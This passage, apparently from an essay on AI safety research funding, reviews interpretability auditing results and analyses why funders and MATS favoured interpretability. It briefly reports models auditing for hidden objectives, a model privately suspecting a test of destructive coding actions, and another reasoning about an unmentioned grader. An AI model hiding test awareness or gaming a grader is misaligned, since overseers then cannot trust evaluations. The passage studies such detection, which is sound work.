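A second AI model wrote the prompts for the three most successful tools, none of which requires access to activations. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but didn't reliably help with the harder ones. Activation oracles were among the best of these tools, while sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any of the models. Aidan Ewart, who helped lead this work, had co-authored Cunningham's paper three years earlier.

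Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that the agent ignored or misread good clues from some tools. They used Haiku 4.5, a small model even at the time, so a more capable investigator might get more out of the tools. That could narrow the gap with ordinary chat, but a better investigator would very likely ask better questions in chat too.

The best evidence for interpretability in 2026 came from Anthropic in May. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a paragraph of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph alone. They scored the result as

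fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

and reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the score requires the paragraph to be true, but the explanations became more informative as training went on. The researchers also checked some of them by intervention. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the explanation mentioned "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse" (and the related words to match), converted the difference back into a steering vector, and altered the rhyme about half the time.

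Anthropic then repeated its hidden-objective game without giving the investigators the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a success rate of 12% to 15% with the new tool and below 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools available. The success rate was still low, but looking inside the model clearly did better on this safety task than the alternatives tested.

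Researchers also used the method to find a fault in a commercial model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the user wasn't a native English speaker, which led researchers to training examples where someone had translated the question but not the answer. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that it suspected a test, though it never said so. In real conversations the figure was under 1%, which is reassuring about the method, but nobody can directly check what the model believed.

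The main problem is that these explanations can be false. They sometimes mention phrases that aren't in the text, and they could just as easily include a motive that isn't there. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by the researcher Chalnev. The system's explanations were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying those activations. An explanation can evidently contain enough detail to identify an activation without describing it well, which is a serious weakness in a tool for monitoring motives.

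Natural language autoencoders are now common in audits before a model's release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in November 2026. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the method revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. The paper also introduces tests based on real auditing tasks and adds training to reduce false claims.

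Very little of this success came from explaining circuits in small models. Anthropic developed the method on its own large models, then released versions for open models, which beginners can try for free on Neuronpedia. Training a new version requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and explaining each activation takes hundreds of tokens, so it would be an expensive first project.

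## Whether ease of entry steered the money

A funder who cared only about safety would still give some weight to ease of entry. Newcomers are more likely to succeed at work they can start quickly and check easily, and a better chance of success raises a project's expected safety value. Critics usually complain that funders backed interpretability because it was easy to start, when they should have asked how much it would improve safety, but these reasons overlap.

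### How much ease of entry should count

Suppose a grant pays for one newcomer's first project. A simple model of what it buys is

value per dollar = (F + T × s) / (M + H)

F is the value of the findings for safety, and T is the value of training someone who stays in safety work. Both are in dollars, measured as the most a donor who cared only about safety would pay. M is the money spent, H is the cost of the mentor's time, and s is the share of newcomers who stay in safety work.

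All the figures in this table are invented.

| Per newcomer | Easy field | Hard field | Easy field once crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings (F) | $30,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Training, if they stay (T) | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Share who stay (s) | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Money (M) | $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Mentor time (H) | $10,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Value per dollar | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

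Until the easier field becomes crowded, the next dollar should go there, even though its findings are worth a third as much, because it trains people at half the cost and most of the value is in the training. Redwood reasoned in roughly this way about REMIX when it counted training among the benefits of a programme whose research might disappoint.

Crowding lowers the value of the findings because newcomers start to repeat each other's work, but it doesn't reverse the ranking here on its own. Even if the findings were worthless, the easy field would return 2.0 per dollar as long as half the newcomers stayed. The ranking reverses when there are also too few jobs for the newcomers. With findings worth $10,000, the easy field falls behind once fewer than 42.5% of them stay.

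Strictly, s should count only people who wouldn't have worked on safety anyway. The formula also leaves out the newcomers' time, which may be the largest cost. Survey answers in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* implied that fellows valued their time at $160 an hour. At that rate, the 960 hours a pair of fellows spends on a paper are worth about $154,000, compared with roughly $100,000 for everything MATS and the mentor put in. If those fellows could have done more for safety in another field, attracting them to interpretability had a high opportunity cost, even though the experiments cost almost nothing.

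Nobody has measured F or T for a real programme, so we can't use the model to work out whether interpretability got too much money. Under the model, though, a funder could have favoured an easy field for good reasons, and those reasons would weaken as the field filled up. The Long-Term Future Fund gave much the same explanation for becoming stricter about interpretability grants.

### Five explanations for the money

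Funders may also have had reasons unrelated to ease of entry. The table shows what we should expect to see if each of five explanations were the main one.

| Main cause | Who gets the money | When | Once other areas are as cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entry cost | Mostly beginners | After free tools and tutorials appear | Interpretability's share falls |
| Belief in the safety case | Experts as well as beginners | While expectations are high | Little change unless expectations change |
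| Supply of willing mentors | Whoever those mentors can take on | As mentors volunteer | Little change until other areas have mentors |
| Newcomers' preferences | Applicants, in line with their interests | As applications arrive | Newcomers still favour interpretability |
| Lack of visible alternatives | Anyone who wants technical work | Until someone makes a good case for another area | Little further change, because people move when they hear the case |

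Ease of entry explains the early funding poorly. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals led to interpretability grants for five professors, who didn't need an easy first project, and TransformerLens didn't exist until 2022. Ease of entry better explains the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to beginners, which became much more common after tools like TransformerLens appeared. It also fits the later fall in interpretability's share at MATS, but MATS had already decided on a cut by spring 2024, before coding agents made other fields convenient for beginners.

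Belief in the safety case explains the experts' choices better than ease of entry does. In the transcript of his interview with Wiblin, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda describes how he came to the field. He had heard that nobody could understand neural networks, which he found extremely depressing. Then he read Chris Olah's work on image models, which had some neurons that responded to curves and others that responded to anything connected with Donald Trump. He thought researchers might be able to understand a whole network, and that seemed worth trying even though they could easily fail. This is an expected-value argument, which would make little sense for someone who just wanted an easy project.

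Support also weakened after bad results, as expected if belief in the field mattered. Redwood left the field after its tests went badly, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call asked applicants to show that their methods beat simpler ones. However, belief depends partly on ease. Olah's results persuaded Nanda partly because they were vivid and easy to check, and a field that produces such results quickly will win people over sooner than an equally valuable one that takes years to show anything.

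In summer 2023, MATS turned down only about two of the people who offered to mentor, so its mix of subjects depended largely on who had volunteered. It invited seven governance and strategy researchers that summer, and only one was interested. For the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes, it approached 25 governance researchers and heard from seven more who were interested. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote under the winter retrospective that the supply of mentors was clearly what limited a larger move into governance. He suspected that some governance researchers didn't want to be associated with MATS's Berkeley community.

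By winter 2024–25, MATS had many more mentor applicants than it needed. *MATS Mentor Selection*, by Filan and Kidd, reports that 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to have 80. Interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of the accepted mentors than of the applicants, while people working on evaluations, oversight and control made up a larger share. This is strong evidence that the earlier mix of mentors partly reflected who was available.

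Newcomers' preference for interpretability seems to have lasted longer than any cost advantage. In 2026, when a MATS fellow could afford a first project in almost any area, interpretability still had the most applicants per stream. In the discussion under *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, one commenter had talked to a fair number of people entering the field, who found interpretability easier to understand than other safety work, its projects "cleaner", and the subject a less strange choice for an academic. Another commenter was confident that many young researchers picked it because the skills would help them get well-paid machine learning jobs. Someone suggested in reply that people who already liked machine learning engineering were drawn to interpretability. These preferences explain who applied better than they explain who got the money, since MATS reduced interpretability's share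 while it was still the most popular subject.

### Ngo's argument about alternatives

Ngo thought people crowded into interpretability because they didn't see equally promising alternatives, and told Segerie in 2023 that the best way to correct the balance was to explain clearly in writing why other directions were worth pursuing. Segerie had named several, but Ngo thought he had mostly asserted their value. Segerie replied that his list was already good, but accepted that he hadn't made the positive case for governance and said he hoped to do so in a later post.

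AI control provides a test of Ngo's explanation. If he was right, people should have moved to a good alternative once someone explained it, even if it was still awkward to start. Redwood published its first control paper in December 2023, and a few months later MATS planned a much larger share for oversight and control. As late as July 2025, Nanda thought control had worse teaching materials than interpretability. Control therefore seems to have attracted people before it became easy to enter, which favours Ngo's explanation over ease of entry. The test is rough because MATS decided the shares and its category included other kinds of oversight.

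The same exchange complicates Ngo's explanation. A reader suggested that anyone who wanted a principled understanding of neural networks should work on mathematical theories of how they learn, such as the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of extremely wide networks. Ngo agreed that this was worth thinking about, but he doubted that such theories would connect networks to the real world, which he considered essential. He knew of an alternative and judged it worse. For someone like him, lacking alternatives is very close to believing in interpretability. The two are easier to tell apart in beginners, who may never have heard the case for anything else.

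### The AI companies' own teams

Easy entry for beginners can't explain why AI companies set up interpretability teams. These companies can hire experienced engineers and assign them to almost any subject, so they didn't need to pick one that suited beginners. Olah's group at OpenAI began publishing its series on circuits in March 2020. Anthropic, founded in 2021, did interpretability research from the start and published its first major paper on transformers that December. Both came before TransformerLens, REMIX and Nanda's list of open problems. Google DeepMind published its study of Chinchilla in July 2023, and by 2025 it had at least two interpretability teams, one led by Nanda and another by Been Kim.

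Their spending also helped make entry easy. Nanda worked under Olah at Anthropic before he wrote TransformerLens, and he has credited one of Anthropic's in-house tools as an inspiration for it. Google later released Gemma Scope for free. A newcomer in 2024 had an easy first project partly because companies had already decided interpretability was worth spending a lot of money on.

*A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* argues that companies had commercial motives for supporting interpretability. It compares the field to the American space programme, whose rockets were also useful for missiles, and suggests that companies favour research that could make their models more capable. Several people who replied were doubtful. One said that interpretability hadn't yet led to any major capability advance that wouldn't have happened without it, and thought it was popular because researchers can make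 progress on well-defined projects and get quick feedback, while most research that might help with much more capable AI is "utterly soul grinding". Another thought companies liked to sponsor junior interpretability work because they knew how to judge it and could later move the researchers into commercial jobs. A third was sceptical that Google supported Nanda's MATS stream for that reason.

They were mostly arguing from personal experience, so this doesn't settle what the companies wanted. But it does suggest a reason for funding interpretability that people often confuse with ease of entry. Managers who know machine learning can tell whether an interpretability experiment was done well, and they may find it much harder to judge a philosophical argument about what a future AI would do. That would favour interpretability even if the field were hard for junior researchers to enter.

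### How MATS chose its mentors

At first, MATS chose its mentors informally. Kidd told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* in February 2026 that he picked the second programme's mentors mainly from people whose writing had influenced him or who were around the Berkeley office where he worked. When MATS got funding for 60 participants, he began to worry that this was an arbitrary way to shape a field, and that an early emphasis on some research directions could have lasting effects.

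By winter 2023–24, MATS had written criteria for assessing mentors. It asked how much catastrophic risk from AI would fall if a mentor's research got more support, what trusted experts thought of the mentor and their plans, and how much could be learned from trying an unusual approach. It also considered the mentor's experience, what they would otherwise do with their time, and how supporting them would affect the wider field. The criteria didn't include how easily a beginner could start.

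Money had a less direct influence. According to the winter retrospective, the number of places depended on how much MATS raised, which depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for that round's mentors. Open Philanthropy gave $732,631 towards the winter programme. MATS also singled out Tristan Hume, a co-author of some of Anthropic's interpretability papers, among the Manifund donors who had made the programme possible. Kidd had already told a reader of the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* that the choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". He largely agreed with those preferences but wanted more funders so that MATS could support more speculative work.

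### How a bias could spread without anyone intending it

A process like this can favour a quick field even if everyone involved is trying to reduce risk. In another invented example, two fields are equally valuable for safety, and each starts with ten mentors who take three fellows apiece. In every round, 75% of fellows in the quick field finish a paper in time, compared with 50% in the slow field. One in ten of the fellows who finish becomes a mentor in the next round.

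quick field: 30 fellows × 75% × 10% = 2.25 new mentors, or 22.5% growth

slow field: 30 fellows × 50% × 10% = 1.5 new mentors, or 15% growth

With two rounds a year, the quick field has about 34 mentors after three years and the slow field has 23. The quick field then has 59% of the places, though nobody preferred it. By that point it also has more papers and better-known people, so an observer may reasonably conclude that it is more promising.

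A critic of MATS described this kind of loop in 2024. Quick, visible work makes a subject look productive, so more people fund it and work on it. The critic imagined a field with 10,000 researchers in mechanistic interpretability and ten in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason. Interpretability would have nearly all the jobs, money and project ideas, and nearly all the researchers would say it was the best direction. A training programme that tried to meet the field's needs would therefore keep producing more interpretability researchers. The critic wanted MATS to help correct the field's direction, but acknowledged that this would be hard.

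A funder can also inherit its mix of subjects from a training programme. After the winter 2023–24 programme, 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue their work, and the fund supported 30 of them. Interpretability was that cohort's largest subject. A fund that approves 71% of applicants from such a group will make many interpretability grants even if it has no preference for the subject.

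MATS has tried to prevent some of this. In winter 2024–25, it asked 12 advisers from safety non-profits, AI companies, policy organisations and grantmakers to rate mentor applicants, and at least three of them reviewed nearly every application. MATS generally accepted applicants who scored 7 out of 10 or more. It accepted some who scored between 5 and 7 to add variety, and for neglected subjects it gave extra attention to specialists' ratings. Even so, interpretability had a somewhat larger share of fellows than of mentors. The advisers also recommended how many fellows each mentor should have, so part of the difference may reflect their opinion of those mentors.

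By summer 2026, MATS had 275 mentor applicants and 30 advisers to rate them. Kidd told Haimes that MATS accepted roughly the top 10% by rating and rejected the bottom 40%. About half of the accepted mentors came from the group in between, where MATS used its own records of returning mentors and looked for people who would add neglected subjects. This gives MATS a lot of room to correct the advisers' mistakes, if it notices them.

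MATS may not notice if it overrates a subject, because it set out to reproduce its main funder's judgement. Kidd said that from the beginning he tried to understand how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions and to build a better version of that process, using the top experts it would consult. This was a sensible way to get good advice, and he thinks it helped MATS survive when many other programmes didn't. But if those experts overrate a subject, MATS and the funder will probably make the same mistake. Kidd also mentioned Coefficient Giving's grants as one possible guide to which organisations matter when MATS looks at where its alumni work. He called that evidence only "somewhat independent", and even that seems too strong, because the same people may have advised on both the mentors and the grants.

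### What programme leaders and grantmakers have said

Haimes suggested to Kidd that choosing mentors this way amounted to choosing them for the funding they would bring in. Kidd answered "not at all". He said that grant managers had discussed the choice of research with MATS much more in its early days, when it was unproven. For at least the last two and a half years, he said, Coefficient Giving had trusted MATS to decide, and MATS hadn't consulted it.

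That would take MATS's independence back to about August 2023, which is hard to fully reconcile with its own reports. The retrospective on the following winter still said that funders' enthusiasm for the mentors affected the number of places, and it described the advisory board as still planned. Kidd's denial is more convincing for the programmes since then. But his denial was about whether funders influenced MATS's choices, and neither answer would show that anyone favoured interpretability because beginners could do it.

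Kidd came closer to that subject in January 2026, when he explained to The Cognitive Revolution why MATS had so few governance researchers. He thinks governance research is harder to do well because it is often less clear what would be useful, and he sees many more promising technical directions to pursue. This tractability argument openly affects who gets a place, but it concerns how easily a good researcher can find useful work, not how easily a beginner can start. It also favours technical work in general. In the same interview, Kidd said that the field's main strategy, judged by money and people, was to use AI systems to speed up alignment research, an approach he linked with AI control. Interpretability can contribute to that strategy, but he didn't present it as the centre.

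Nanda has spoken more directly about where researchers go than about where money goes. He told Wiblin that interpretability attracts too large a share of newcomers, and he worried that too few people were excited about making AI safe in the first place, for example through better oversight of capable systems or training that holds up under attack. He is also a small funder. Manifund's page for him lists two recent grants labelled as interpretability research, for $15,000 and $5,400. It also lists $19,200 for a MATS project on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated data, and $7,900 for work on stopping models from cheating during training. So although he is a leading interpretability mentor and could easily favour beginners in his own field, he has been giving a good part of his budget to other work.

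Small funders often give reasons that involve people they know. In 2023, four Manifund regrantors, including Kidd and Evan Hubinger, gave a total of $143,200 to explore developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure forms during training. Hubinger had mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting, because Hubinger had information about Hoogland that other donors lacked. This is a good reason to make a grant, and it is unrelated to the cost of the work. But it favors subjects that already have many mentors, since their students are more likely to know a funder.

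Whether this money came at the expense of better work depends on what else it could have paid for. Kidd told Haimes that other donors, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Navigation Fund, try to fill the gaps that Coefficient Giving leaves but have great difficulty finding anything worth funding. He called this a strong claim, and soon added that many things that should get funding don't, though he didn't think a shortage of money was necessarily the problem. If he's right about 2026, an extra interpretability grant now takes little away from other safety research. In winter 2023–24, however, MATS was short of money, so each place that went to interpretability left one fewer for other subjects.
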